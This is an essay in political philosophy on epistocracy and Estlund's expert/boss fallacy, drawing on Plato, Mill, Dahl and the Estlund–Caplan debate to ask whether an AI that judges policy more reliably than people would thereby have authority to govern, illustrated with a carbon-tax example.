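# Does superior judgment give an AI the right to rule? The expert/boss fallacy and the case for epistocracy

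## What does it mean to say that those who know best should rule?

An epistocracy is a political system that distributes power according to knowledge or competence. The word is recent, but the idea is about as old as political philosophy, and the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, called it the major rival that democratic ideas have always had. Its defenders have nearly always wanted to give power to people, such as philosophers, graduates or trained officials. But an AI system might come to judge policy questions more reliably than any minister, civil service or electorate. Would it then have a right to govern, or should an elected government simply do as it recommends? Much of the difficulty in answering comes from a few words that people often use interchangeably, although they mean different things.

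### Power, authority and legitimacy

When someone drives at 70 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 55, the police can stop the car, fine the driver and go to court if the driver refuses to pay. Like an armed gang with a roadblock, the police have power, which is the ability to make people do things or suffer for not doing them.

Authority is the power to place others under a duty by telling them what to do. If the state has authority over the road, drivers ought to keep to 55 because the state set that limit, and they would have to keep to 50 if it had set 50 instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give "content-independent" reasons, which come from who issued the directive and not from its merits. Drivers have a duty to go slowly past a school even without a sign, so the evidence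 of authority lies in other duties, those that would not exist without the command.

Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of enforcing laws and commands by coercion. Whether the state may fine a speeding driver is a separate question from whether the driver has a duty to obey the speed limit. Perhaps the limit creates no duty of its own, because drivers' only duty to others is not to drive dangerously. The state might still do no wrong in fining people who drive past a school at 90. Or perhaps drivers do have a duty to obey the limit, but it would be wrong to imprison them for a first offence.

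David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the two words in much this way, except that for him the permission to enforce a command has to come from the process that produced it. Theorists outside political philosophy, often following the sociologist Max Weber, tend to speak of "legitimate authority" where subjects by and large accept a government's claim to rule. Most political philosophers would call that a de facto authority and leave open whether it has any right to rule. Philosophers also disagree about what legitimacy involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* contrasts John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein, who tie legitimacy to the justification of coercion, with a widely held view that ties it to the justification of authority. The moral senses are the ones at issue with AI. If most people willingly obeyed an AI government, it would be a de facto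 authority, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone owed it obedience.

### What an expert has

To have expertise on a subject is to judge it more reliably than others do. An economist who calls recessions correctly six times in ten is an expert on recessions if everyone else manages five, despite being wrong four times in ten. Estlund likewise stresses that saying some people know more than others about politics doesn't imply that anyone's knowledge is perfect. Expertise is also specific to a subject. As Dahl remarks, nobody would rather have a theoretical physicist than a good mechanic repair their car. The source of the reliability doesn't matter, so a machine whose diagnoses are right more often than a physician's has the greater expertise, whether or not it understands illness in anything like the way the physician does.

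An expert's judgment gives other people a reason to believe something. When a doctor concludes that a lump is malignant, for example, the patient has a reason to believe it is. Philosophers call such an expert a theoretical authority. A practical authority, by contrast, issues directives that give people reasons to act. A patient who accepts the doctor's diagnosis is still free to refuse the operation. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring authority over others from superior knowledge alone.

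Knowing what a policy will do also differs from judging whether to adopt it. Dahl gives homely examples. Preserving a wilderness may cost miners and timber workers their jobs, and benefits for the elderly may fall as a burden on the young. Evidence can establish how many jobs and how large a burden. It cannot, in Dahl's view, settle how much of one good to give up for another, which takes an ethical judgment and not a scientific one. Estlund is readier to speak of knowledge here, in a deliberately thin sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and some people see such things more clearly than others do. (Hardly anyone doubts that some people see them less clearly.)

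The claim that those who know best should rule depends on their having both sorts of expertise. A system that was reliable only about facts could show a government the consequences of every option, but the government would still have to choose one.

### Philosopher-rulers, extra votes and guardians

Plato gave the idea its most famous form in *The Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Its main speaker, Socrates, asks who should guard a city's laws, and likens people with no knowledge of true justice and goodness to the blind. He then compares the city to a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but slightly deaf, slightly short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and all deny that steering can be taught. A true pilot, who stands for the philosopher, has to study the seasons, the stars and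 the winds, but the crew would dismiss such a person as a star-gazer. Socrates adds that just as sick people go to the physician, those who need governing should go to those who are able to govern.

Plato required more of rulers than knowledge. They also had to match other people in experience and virtue and pass tests of pleasure, pain and danger, and he expected very few to qualify. In *The Republic*, Socrates hopes that the public will come to support these rulers, but their right to rule does not depend on this. At one point he looks to some necessity that will compel philosophers to take charge of the city, willing or not, and the city to obey them. The historical Socrates may have been more cautious than the character. As Estlund reads him, he thought that the wise have a special claim to rule, but that nobody was wise enough to make that claim.

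In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a much milder proposal, that nearly every adult should have a vote and some should have several. He argued that a person may follow his own opinion in matters that concern only him, however much wiser his neighbours are. But when two people have a joint interest and disagree, one of them must give way, and Mill thought it worse for the person with better judgment to yield to the other. National affairs are also a joint concern, but nobody has to yield entirely, because a voting system can count everyone's opinion and give some opinions more weight.

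Mill conceded that it is hard to find out who is wiser. He thought this impossible between two individuals but roughly feasible for large groups. Until the country had a trustworthy system of examinations, occupation would be the measure. A foreman would rank above an ordinary labourer, a banker above a tradesman, and members of the learned professions higher still, perhaps after three years in the work so that nobody took up a post for the sake of the votes. University graduates would also qualify for extra votes. Wealth would not count, except as a stopgap, because it depends too much on luck. Anyone, however poor, should be able to earn the extra votes by passing an examination.

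Mill also held that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined, because they would then pass laws to benefit their own class, as he feared uneducated voters would. Within that limit, he meant plural voting as an ideal, not an emergency measure. He would have kept it even if equal voting had turned out well, because he thought a constitution should not declare ignorance entitled to as much power as knowledge.

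Dahl called the Platonic version guardianship and stated it in a form that might tempt a modern reader. His would-be guardians promise to give everyone's interests equal consideration and say only that they know better how to achieve the common good. Dahl argued that they are claiming both that they have superior knowledge of the ends and means of government and that their devotion to the public good is strong enough to survive holding power. He doubted the claim to knowledge, largely because policy involves ethical trade-offs. Against the claim to devotion, he cited Lord Acton on the tendency of power to corrupt. Questions also remained about who would choose the first guardians and their successors, and how anyone would remove a bad one.

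Dahl liked the adage that experts belong "on tap, not on top". He concluded that no adults are so definitely better qualified than the rest that a state should entrust them with complete and final authority. He also raised, but did not solve, the problem of how a democracy can rely on experts as heavily as modern policy requires and still keep its citizens politically equal.

Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and uses it to mean rule by a knowledgeable few. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) objected in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that this is only the extreme end of a range. Judges' votes might count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes in one on schools, so a person could have more say than others on some issues and less on the rest. He also pointed out that most people already accept one moderate epistocracy, the political authority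 of adults over children. The broader usage is more useful because it covers Mill as well as Plato, along with recent proposals to weight or restrict the vote by competence.

An AI epistocracy is rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people. Such an AI would have to outdo not only the best economist in the finance ministry but also whole parliaments and electorates, with all the information scattered among their members. Dahl was comparing adults with other adults. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might appear to meet the knowledge requirements that Dahl thought no human group could meet. We would then have to ask whether the case against guardians rested on human shortcomings or on something about government itself.

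### An AI and a carbon tax

How far an AI rules depends on what people do with its judgments. Suppose a country taxes carbon dioxide by the tonne and sets the rate once a year. It has an AI that judges climate and tax policy more reliably than its economists, officials or voters, and this year the AI judges that the rate should be $90. That figure depends partly on facts, such as how far emissions would fall and what would happen to heating bills and steel exports. It also depends on value judgments, such as how much a poor household today should give up for the sake of people alive in 2100. The AI could forecast the effects of a $90 tax without making those value judgments, but it could not recommend $90 without making them.

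Suppose parliament consults the AI. Ministers read the figure and the reasons for it, weigh them against other advice and what voters will accept, and parliament enacts a rate, which may be $90 or $70. The AI's figure works like the doctor's diagnosis. It is evidence about the right rate and doesn't oblige anyone to pay anything. Parliament could adopt the AI's figure ten years in a row and still be the one deciding, as long as its members considered the case for it each time and would have voted differently if they had found that case weak.

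Now suppose that the government always adopts the AI's advice. The constitution is unchanged, and parliament's vote still turns a number into law. But perhaps because of an election promise or just out of habit, the bill always contains the number the AI produced, and nobody in parliament asks whether it is right. The AI has no legal power, but it determines what every firm in the country pays. This is wholesale deference, a standing practice of adopting an AI's policy judgment without deciding the matter independently.

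Or the AI may formally hold office. If a statute sets the carbon tax at whatever rate the AI issues, $90 becomes law on publication, without a vote. The nearest human precedents are bodies such as central banks, constitutional courts and regulatory agencies. Rost notes that democracies routinely delegate decisions to such bodies without electing the people who make them, and that this works because legislatures and electorates can monitor the bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. An AI's office could range from easily revocable control of one tax to permanent control of everything a government does, which is closer to what Plato had in mind.

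If the parliament that consults the AI settles on $90, a steelworks pays the same tax in all three cases. The cases differ when somebody disagrees. Suppose the AI's figure jumps to $140 the next year, and most members of parliament would think this absurd if they studied it. A parliament that merely consults the AI does study it, and votes for less. Under wholesale deference, the same majority already has the power to vote for less, but its members would first have to study the figure closely enough to object, which their practice of deferring spares them from doing, and then break with that practice. If the AI holds office, $140 is already the law. Parliament would have to amend the statute that created the office, assuming the constitution still allows it, and until then a steelworks that paid only $90 would be breaking the law.

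The source of any moral duty to pay also changes. When parliament has voted, whether after real debate or out of deference, any duty to pay comes from parliament's authority. The question about deference is whether parliament may use its authority that way. An AI in office issues the command itself. If the steelworks has a duty to pay $140 because the AI set that rate, the AI must have authority over the steelworks, and anyone who claims this duty exists has to explain where that authority comes from.

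## Why does knowing best not give anyone the right to rule?

When the better of two candidates loses an election, her supporters may be certain that she would have governed well and that the country has made a mistake. They still don't think that anyone has to pay the taxes she would have set. Defenders of epistocracy need an argument that leads from the judgment that someone would rule best to the conclusion that other people are under that person's authority. Estlund reconstructs it in three steps:

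1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone made the decision.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else does.
3. Their superior knowledge warrants their having political authority over everyone else.

Estlund calls these the truth tenet, the knowledge tenet and the authority tenet. Together they entail that the few should rule, so a democrat has to reject at least one of them. He assumes that people who know what is best would try to do it about as conscientiously as ordinary citizens would. This sets aside cases like an expert who takes bribes, who would be a bad ruler for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

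### Denying truth, denying expertise

If one law can be better than another only in the sense that people prefer it, political experts have nothing to be expert in. Estlund finds versions of this denial of any standard beyond preference in very different schools of thought. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that there is no such thing as the common good, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the notion of a higher law belonged to the premodern world. Estlund points out in *Making truth safe for democracy* that the motive is often political. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of the mathematical theory of collective choice, was wary of an objective social good partly because people could use it to justify "government by the elite, secular or religious".

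Estlund thinks that rejecting the truth tenet has unacceptable consequences. Anyone who rejects it has to say that civil rights campaigners were confused to believe that racial discrimination was already unjust before any legislature had voted on it. It also becomes hard to say what is good about democracy. Fairness alone doesn't explain it, because tossing a coin between two bills also gives all citizens the same chance of changing the result, which is zero. A coin toss costs far less than an election, yet hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss. Estlund thinks this is because people expect voters' opinions to contain at least some intelligence. Saying that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts doesn't help either, because someone who holds that theory can still oppose discrimination whatever parliament decides and think that some people have better moral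 attitudes than others.

The knowledge tenet looks easier to deny because it seems to conflict with the idea that all people are moral equals. But defenders of equal respect don't usually base it on equal judgment. They know that upbringing and education affect how well people tell right from wrong, and they think everyone is owed respect regardless. Another objection is that nobody can name a political expert whom everyone else would accept. Estlund agrees, and much of his own case depends on this, but disagreement about who is wiser doesn't show that nobody is wiser.

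Estlund therefore grants the other two tenets, at least for the sake of argument, and argues against the authority tenet. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most citizens have never consented to their government. Political authority therefore needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone is enough.

### Estlund and Caplan on bosses

He had tried out this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan in a November 2006 debate, collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Caplan argued that voters' errors about economics are systematic, so they add up instead of cancelling out. In one survey, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason the American economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Caplan's main remedy was to leave more to markets and less to voters. He also suggested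 letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers strike down laws as "uneconomical", and giving graduates an extra vote, as Britain had done before 1949.

Estlund argued in Cato Unbound's *Outsmarting Democracy?* (2006) that a proper examination for voters would have to cover more than economics, including when to risk American lives in a war overseas and how much personal liberty to give up to protect the traditional family. He saw no reason to expect economists to excel at those questions. In the decades before 1949, an electorate weighted towards graduates would have been whiter, more male and more Protestant than the country, and he doubted that it would have done better on racial justice. Caplan answered that his statistics already controlled for such traits. Estlund replied that researchers now know to control for race and gender, but many people in the 1930s did not, and some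 other trait that goes with a degree might be distorting graduates' judgment today. He claimed only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this.

Estlund's main objection would stand even if economists did know best. He wrote that economists might outperform the electorate, and his "morally wise mother" might outperform the economists, but neither would be entitled to rule. In a later post on Cato Unbound, he compared Caplan's reasoning to "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule". He called this the expert/boss fallacy and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

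Estlund then considered a principle that might fill the gap, that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. Under this principle, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else if Catholicism were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could decide by themselves whether it was. Estlund thought this plainly unacceptable, and no better with "economists" in place of "Catholics". He later reminded Caplan that the question was still open, and Caplan never answered it directly.

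Caplan gave another good reply in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He pointed out that a majority that votes for a tariff is bossing consumers around, and that economists who block the tariff are protecting them. If it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, he asked, how much more arrogant is it to do so *without* knowing better? Caplan didn't want experts to run anyone's private life, even if they were sure what was best for that person. But when a majority imposes price controls on petrol, everyone has to queue, including those who opposed them.

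Estlund conceded in *On Bosses*, on Cato Unbound, that majorities boss people as much as a panel of economists would. He had never meant that no boss could be legitimate, and he thought that "What makes you boss?" sometimes had a satisfactory answer, but that "Because I know best" wasn't one. Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that this answer was much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

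Caplan was right about numbers, and Estlund more or less agreed, writing that the approval of more people does little by itself to justify an arrangement. The expert/boss objection is therefore not an argument for democracy. An elected parliament needs a justification as much as a council of economists does, and Estlund has to provide one separately. He claims, roughly, that democratic procedures make better decisions than chance would, in a way that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. He gave the same answer when Caplan asked him, in Cato Unbound's *Question for Estlund* (2006), how he could care about the quality of decisions and still refuse to overrule a majority that gets them wrong. Estlund said that a majority's authority has limits, so it may not boil anyone in oil, but that a mistake alone doesn't cancel its authority.

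Caplan's tariff example proves less than it seems to, because a council that can strike down legislation can strike down a repeal as easily as a new tax. If parliament voted to abolish its carbon tax and a council of economists annulled the vote, a steelworks would have to keep paying the tax because of the economists' decision. The economists would then be its bosses in Estlund's sense.

### Principles that might close the gap

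An epistocrat could accept the Catholic example and say that if Catholicism were true, including its political teachings, Catholics should govern. That is consistent, though few non-Catholics would welcome it. A bigger problem is that if being correct gives someone the right to rule, they have authority only for the decisions they get right. Suppose the best carbon tax is $90. The steelworks would then have to obey an order to pay $90 but not an order to pay $95. It would have to work out the best rate before it knew whether to obey, and by then it would not need the order.

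The principle is more defensible if it gives authority to whoever is most reliable overall, since an occasional mistake would not then end that authority. But a stronger version of the religious example still counts against it. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, imagines a pope with "a pipeline to God's will", about as reliable as a source can be, and denies that this would permit anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

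Whether someone deserves a post can help settle who should fill it, if the post and its powers already exist. If a hospital hires the director's nephew over a much better surgeon, the surgeon has a complaint against the hospital. But patients don't have to let her operate on them, and if the town has no hospital, her skill doesn't oblige anyone to build one. Estlund grants that experts are in some respects "the most qualified for the job" of ruling, but an epistocrat who argues that experts deserve that job still needs to show that there should be a post with power over everyone else.

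Mill's claim that wiser people should have more say is harder to dismiss, because he limited it to joint concerns. If two neighbours must agree on a drain for both their houses and one is a plumber, it seems unfair for the other's opinion to prevail. The example is persuasive partly because both neighbours know which of them is the plumber. If each sincerely thought the other a fool about drains, neither could expect the other to think that overruling them was unfair.

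The right to rule may depend on what the governed deserve rather than on what the expert deserves. Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that some citizens should not have power over the rest because they are incompetent, which doesn't require claiming that experts are entitled to power. Joseph Raz would justify an authority by showing that obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. Under both proposals, superior knowledge is not enough to justify authority.

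Estlund also proposes a principle he calls normative consent. It starts from an oddity in the traditional view that nobody is under another person's authority without consenting to it. Its defenders agree that consent sometimes doesn't count. When a driver tells an armed robber to take the car, the robber gains no right to it. Yet they treat every refusal as effective, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund thinks that if it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal may have no effect, leaving the person who refuses bound as if he had agreed.

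In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. If authority required actual consent, Joe's despicable refusal would free him from any duty to follow her instructions. Estlund concludes that Joe is under her authority whether he agrees or not. The same would be true if she had been too busy to ask him, since his refusal would have changed nothing.

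Some refusals are binding even when they are wrong. A person who has often borrowed a friend's car may be wrong to refuse to lend his own, but the friend still has no right to take it. A refusal of sex always forbids it, even if the person had promised otherwise. But a flatmate who refuses all music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits he has no criterion that sorts all such cases. He does point out that authority only puts people under a duty. It doesn't permit anyone to touch Joe or his belongings, so whether someone may force him to help is a separate question, about legitimacy.

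Hall (2024) argues in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* that Joe has no duty to consent to anything. He has an urgent duty to help the injured, which may well require following the attendant's lead, but he has good reason not to give her authority over him. He would also have reason to obey only orders that serve the rescue, whereas a true authority's orders are supposed to give him reason to obey regardless of their content.

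Estlund anticipated part of this. Suppose the attendant sends Joe for bandages, and Joe correctly believes it would be wiser to get fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high, and that this shows the attendant has authority and is not just a good leader. But arguing wastes time in a rescue, and the rescue will probably fail if all the passengers follow their own plans. So Joe's duty to the injured may be enough by itself to require him to go along with small mistakes. A better test would be a case where he could fetch the water first without delaying or confusing anyone, and would help more people by doing so. If that would still be wrong, the attendant has authority over him, but it's far from obvious that it would be wrong.

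Even if normative consent works, it offers the epistocrat only limited help. Knowledge does contribute to the attendant's authority, since her training is part of why Joe should accept it. But a surgeon watching the rescue on television might know better than she does what Joe should do next, and would have no authority over him. The attendant is also dealing with an emergency and is in a position to organise people.

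Estlund tries to defend democracy with normative consent. He argues that a society without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster, so people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system. He thinks something similar holds for democratic lawmaking. Hall replies that this reasoning would favour epistocracy, because a procedure that kept out the plainly ignorant would solve the same problems better. Normative consent by itself seems to favour whichever government decides best, so to avoid endorsing epistocracy, Estlund has to rely on his claim that reasonable people could reject any procedure that excludes the plainly ignorant.

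### Is it a fallacy?

When Estlund introduced the term in his book, he admitted that he had not yet shown the inference to be a fallacy. "Fallacy" fits the reasoning of someone who says "I know best, so I should rule" and thinks nothing more is needed. It doesn't fit the three-step argument, which includes the authority tenet as a premise and is valid. If the tenet is false, the argument fails because of a false premise, not because of bad logic. Leaving out a premise can also be fine when everyone accepts it, as in "It's raining, so take an umbrella," which assumes that people want to stay dry.

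The authority tenet is different because so many people reject it once it is stated. Viehoff remarks in *Authority and Expertise* that most of us think it false, but that it takes work to say why. Part of its appeal comes from the phrase "should rule", which can mean that it would be good if a person ruled, that others ought to put her in office, or that they already have to obey her. A losing candidate's supporters believe that it would be good if she ruled and that the voters should have elected her, but they don't believe that they have to obey her.

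Estlund himself has addressed both of these meanings. In his earlier paper, the premise at issue was that political knowledge is a strong moral reason for the people who have it to hold power. He didn't think denying this was the best way to resist epistocracy, and asked instead how anyone would know who the knowers were. In the book, he rejects the stronger claim that knowledge warrants authority. An epistocrat could consistently give up that claim and keep the weaker one, that competence is a good reason to give someone an office, provided that something else gives the office its authority.

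The charge of fallacy does establish that whoever claims authority over others has to provide the missing premise. Estlund assumes that no one has authority by default, so anyone who claims it must give a moral reason, and knowing best is at most part of such a reason.

### Replacing the economists with an AI

Suppose Caplan had proposed a council of one AI, which judges policy more reliably than anyone else, on moral questions as well as factual ones. The truth tenet is unaffected, because whether a tax of $90 is better than one of $140 doesn't depend on who is judging. The knowledge tenet becomes much harder to reject. An AI has no class or religion, though it might have picked up the prejudices of the people whose writing it learned from. By hypothesis, it would also do well on the moral part of Estlund's examination. Anyone who rejects epistocracy only because no human is wise enough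 to rule, as Socrates perhaps did, would have to reconsider.

Estlund's assumption of good faith also needs more support when the expert is an AI. With human experts, he could take a typical citizen's decency as his baseline, but there is no such baseline for an AI. A system could judge correctly which policy was best and still order a different one, so the epistocrat needs the further premise that the AI would act on its judgment. The argument from desert is also much weaker for an AI. A brilliant economist whom the government passes over may feel wronged, but unless an AI can deserve things, nobody wrongs it by keeping it out of office.

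An AI's greater accuracy does not make the authority tenet more plausible. If an AI is right about taxes 99 times in 100, parliament has an excellent reason to believe what it says, and perhaps to enact the tax it recommends. A parliament that does so isn't treating the AI as its boss, so even complete deference need not involve the expert/boss fallacy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. But if the AI itself orders the steelworks to pay, the fact that it is nearly always right does not explain why the steelworks must obey. Estlund rejected the same justification for obeying the economists, and the AI differs only in being right more often.

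Reliability could matter more under normative consent. Imagine an epidemic in which only an AI can distribute scarce vaccines among hundreds of hospitals quickly enough to prevent thousands of deaths. A hospital manager who refuses to follow its instructions seems much like Joe. If Estlund's principle is sound, the AI might have authority over vaccine deliveries until the epidemic ends. That authority wouldn't extend to a carbon tax, which parliament sets once a year and has months to debate. To extend the argument to an AI government, an epistocrat would have to show that people, including those who doubt the AI's judgment, would be wrong to refuse its authority in ordinary times and on every subject.

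Estlund told Caplan that if the superior wisdom of economists were acceptable to every reasonable point of view, it would justify their rule, within limits, and the argument for democracy would fail. The same should apply to an AI. Estlund conjectured that no claim to know better than other people could meet that condition, but he was thinking of human claims, such as those of his mother, economists, graduates and Catholics.

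## Must political authority be acceptable to every reasonable view?

Estlund's conjecture about claims to know better counts against epistocracy only if political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He argues that it must, so he also has to show that democracy is acceptable to every reasonable point of view.

### The acceptability requirement

Under the acceptability requirement, a justification of political power fails unless it is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Estlund adapts the idea from Rawls, who saw it as an extension of religious toleration. A liberal state doesn't force citizens to profess a creed, even a true one. Rawls argued that it also shouldn't base its constitution on moral or philosophical doctrines that reasonable citizens reject.

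Estlund calls the points of view that count "qualified", because "reasonable" has everyday connotations he wants to avoid. A qualified objection defeats a justification even if nobody makes it, so a government can't satisfy the requirement by persuading or silencing its critics. A government that does satisfy it might still be illegitimate for some other reason. Estlund applies the full requirement only to legitimacy, the permission to coerce, and applies a weaker counterpart to authority.

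If every objection counted, which might seem more respectful, a man who believed that black people were hostile aliens from another planet could block a law protecting their right to vote. Estlund sees no reason to give such an objection any moral weight.

It is less obvious why mistaken objections should ever count. Suppose that Christianity is true, and someone argues as follows:

1. Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance.
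2. The state should use its power to have truths of the utmost importance taught in public schools.
3. The state should therefore use its power to have Christianity taught in public schools.

A non-Christian rejects the first premise and, by assumption, is wrong to do so. Estlund agrees that if both premises are true, so is the conclusion, whoever disagrees with it. But he rejects the second premise, that the state may enforce any important truth, because some truths are open to reasonable doubt. People who care only about truth should care whether this premise is true, so caring about truth is no reason to ignore non-Christians. As he admits, this doesn't show that the second premise is false, only that a defender of compulsory Bible study has to argue for it.

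Estlund does not fully define a qualified view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, including those of Nazis and anyone who simply wants to dominate others, but he counts a great many wrong views as qualified, such as those of atheists if Catholicism is correct.

### Why majority rule might pass

An epistocrat who wants to give graduates extra votes has to claim that graduates are better political judges than other people. Estlund calls such rankings invidious comparisons, and holds that none of them is acceptable to all qualified views. Even citizens who agreed about what justice requires would disagree about who is best at recognising it. Estlund also told Caplan that a reasonable citizen could suspect graduates of a hidden bias.

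But reasonable people also disagree about whether majority rule produces good decisions, so Estlund seems to let democracy win by default. He takes this worry seriously and accepts that majority rule over minorities needs a justification. He argues that unequal votes need an additional one, because they place some people formally and permanently under others. If that extra power has no acceptable justification, nobody is entitled to it.

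The philosopher Yuval Eylon objected that a stable majority can dominate a minority just as permanently. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) answered that a majority is whoever happens to vote the same way, and that the rules don't single those people out. A citizen with one vote can ask of a graduate with two, "why them and not me?", but a citizen who loses an election can't ask that, because the winners had one vote each. He added that if factions took turns at having extra votes, the arrangement might involve no invidious comparison at all. In his view, losing repeatedly is not an injustice in itself, and what matters is whether the laws treat the losers unjustly.

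The formal difference between equal and unequal votes is real, although a minority that has lost every vote for fifty years will take no comfort in it. But it shows only that unequal votes need more justification than equal ones, so Estlund still has to justify equal votes.

### Better than a coin toss

Estlund models that justification on trial by jury. If a jury convicts a woman after a fair trial and her jailer is sure she is innocent, Estlund thinks it would still be wrong for the jailer to free her. Likewise, if the jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours may not punish him themselves. The verdict is binding, within limits, even when it is mistaken. But it would not be binding if the jurors had tossed a coin, because its moral force depends on the tendency of trials, with their evidence, cross-examination and deliberation, to reach correct verdicts.

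Estlund says the same of democratic laws and calls the theory epistemic proceduralism. The theory is proceduralist because a law's legitimacy comes from how people made it, not from whether it is correct. It is epistemic because the procedure must have some tendency to produce correct decisions.

Estlund contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau that only correct laws are legitimate. Rousseau thought that a citizen who loses a properly conducted vote should conclude that he was wrong. Estlund thinks this asks too much, and not only because majorities make mistakes. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement, of which 999 are true. You cut the deck and read that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, which you had no firm opinion about. Estlund doubts that you now have a good reason to believe it, even though you accept that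 the statement is almost certainly true. He admits that this is puzzling, since people readily take a physicist's word about physics. But his theory doesn't depend on solving the puzzle, because it allows an outvoted citizen to go on thinking that the law is mistaken and still have a duty to obey it.

The theory also requires much less of voters than Rousseau's does. If only correct laws were binding, a democracy would have to be right nearly all the time for most of its laws to bind anyone. Estlund requires only that democracy do better than chance and be the best, or close to the best, of the procedures defensible to all qualified views. A wiser group may well exist, but it has no right to rule if reasonable people can doubt that it is wiser.

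Estlund requires that all qualified views be able to accept that democracy does better than chance, and probably that they also be able to accept the conception of justice used to judge this. He attributes democracy's advantage to public discussion. He does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which large majorities are almost always right if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. He points out that voters with systematic prejudices could easily do worse than a coin flip.

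### Who counts as reasonable?

Caplan suspected that the argument was circular. If "reasonable" just meant "popular", Estlund would be defending majority rule by appealing to majority opinion. If it meant something else, Caplan replied on Cato Unbound, many of the public's views about economics were not reasonable. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be the boss.

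The charge of circularity fails. Whether a view is qualified doesn't depend on how many people hold it, so even a view held by nine people in ten can be disqualified. Estlund also defines the requirement without mentioning votes, which leaves open whether an undemocratic government could satisfy it. Caplan's question about the majority is harder to answer. Being wrong about tariffs doesn't make someone crazy or vicious, so error alone can't disqualify a view, but Estlund gives no general account of what does.

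David Enoch made this a central complaint in his 2009 essay *On Estlund's democratic authority*. As Estlund reports it, Enoch objected that Estlund offered little positive argument for the requirement and that his decisions about which views were qualified were "terribly ad hoc". Estlund conceded that, apart from the appeal to toleration, he had mostly answered objections. He also conceded that he had no general theory of qualification, but denied that he needed one. He argued that Enoch himself thought there was something wrong with subjecting atheists to Catholic doctrine, and could reasonably think so without first having a complete theory of the good.

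This reply is fair for clear cases. Hardly anyone needs a theory to see that a Nazi's objection to racial equality should count for nothing, or that an atheist's objection to Catholic rule should count for something. But it is less clear whether someone could reasonably deny that better-educated people vote more wisely, and this is where Mill and Estlund disagree. If each side consults only its own sense of what is reasonable, an epistocrat can call that denial unreasonable as confidently as Estlund calls it reasonable. Enoch's objection therefore doesn't refute the requirement, but it weakens Estlund's conclusion that no epistocrat could ever meet it.

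### Too little or too much

Lippert-Rasmussen used one of Estlund's own examples to argue against that conclusion. In the example, nearly everyone in a country is a Nazi, and the few who aren't have better political judgment. The Nazis deny this, but their objections don't count, so the requirement doesn't prevent the few from ruling. Lippert-Rasmussen concluded that Estlund is himself a kind of epistocrat, and that his quarrel with other epistocrats is over whose views to disregard.

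He also posed a dilemma about the standard for being qualified. If the standard is fixed, everyone in a country might fall below it, some further than others, and Estlund would have no objection to rule by the least crazy. If it depends on what other people in the country think, decent citizens might count as disqualified just because one small group was far more reasonable than they were.

Estlund can escape most of this dilemma by keeping the standard fixed. Since his requirement covers possible views as well as actual ones, it still applies in a country with no qualified citizens. A hypothetical qualified person might agree that the least crazy citizens were wiser than the rest and still object to giving them permanent power over everything. Lippert-Rasmussen also accepts that passing the test would not be enough to give the few authority. But no qualified person would deny that the few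 judge politics better than the Nazis do. So at least one invidious comparison is acceptable to all qualified views, contrary to Estlund's claim that none is. An opponent of epistocracy therefore has to show that reasonable people could dispute the particular comparison being made.

Thomas Mulligan worries that democracy would fail the test too. In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, he proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would defeat every plausible form. An anarchist could reject this constraint, but Estlund can't, because he assumes that some governments are legitimate.

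Mulligan then raises an objection to democracy that mirrors Estlund's objection to extra votes for graduates. He grants that crowds have an advantage. If each voter has a 52% chance of picking the better of two options, and they judge independently, a majority vote among more than 2,633 of them is more reliable than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But shared biases might outweigh that advantage, just as they might outweigh the benefits of education. As evidence for some of these biases, Mulligan cites Caplan's work on the public's distrust of markets and foreigners, and several studies which found that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. Estlund, by contrast, would let citizens reject epistocracy because of a bias that nobody has yet identified. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly thinks an objection isn't qualified if it applies just as well to the alternatives.

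Estlund's defence is that unequal votes need an additional justification. Mulligan replies that if power needs justifying, the default should be anarchy, not democracy. He also notes that Mill's scheme gives nearly everyone a vote, and that citizens of democracies already live under agencies they barely control. The anarchy point is weaker than it looks, because Estlund agrees that no power is legitimate without a justification. He claims only that someone who has already justified elections must still justify giving some people more votes.

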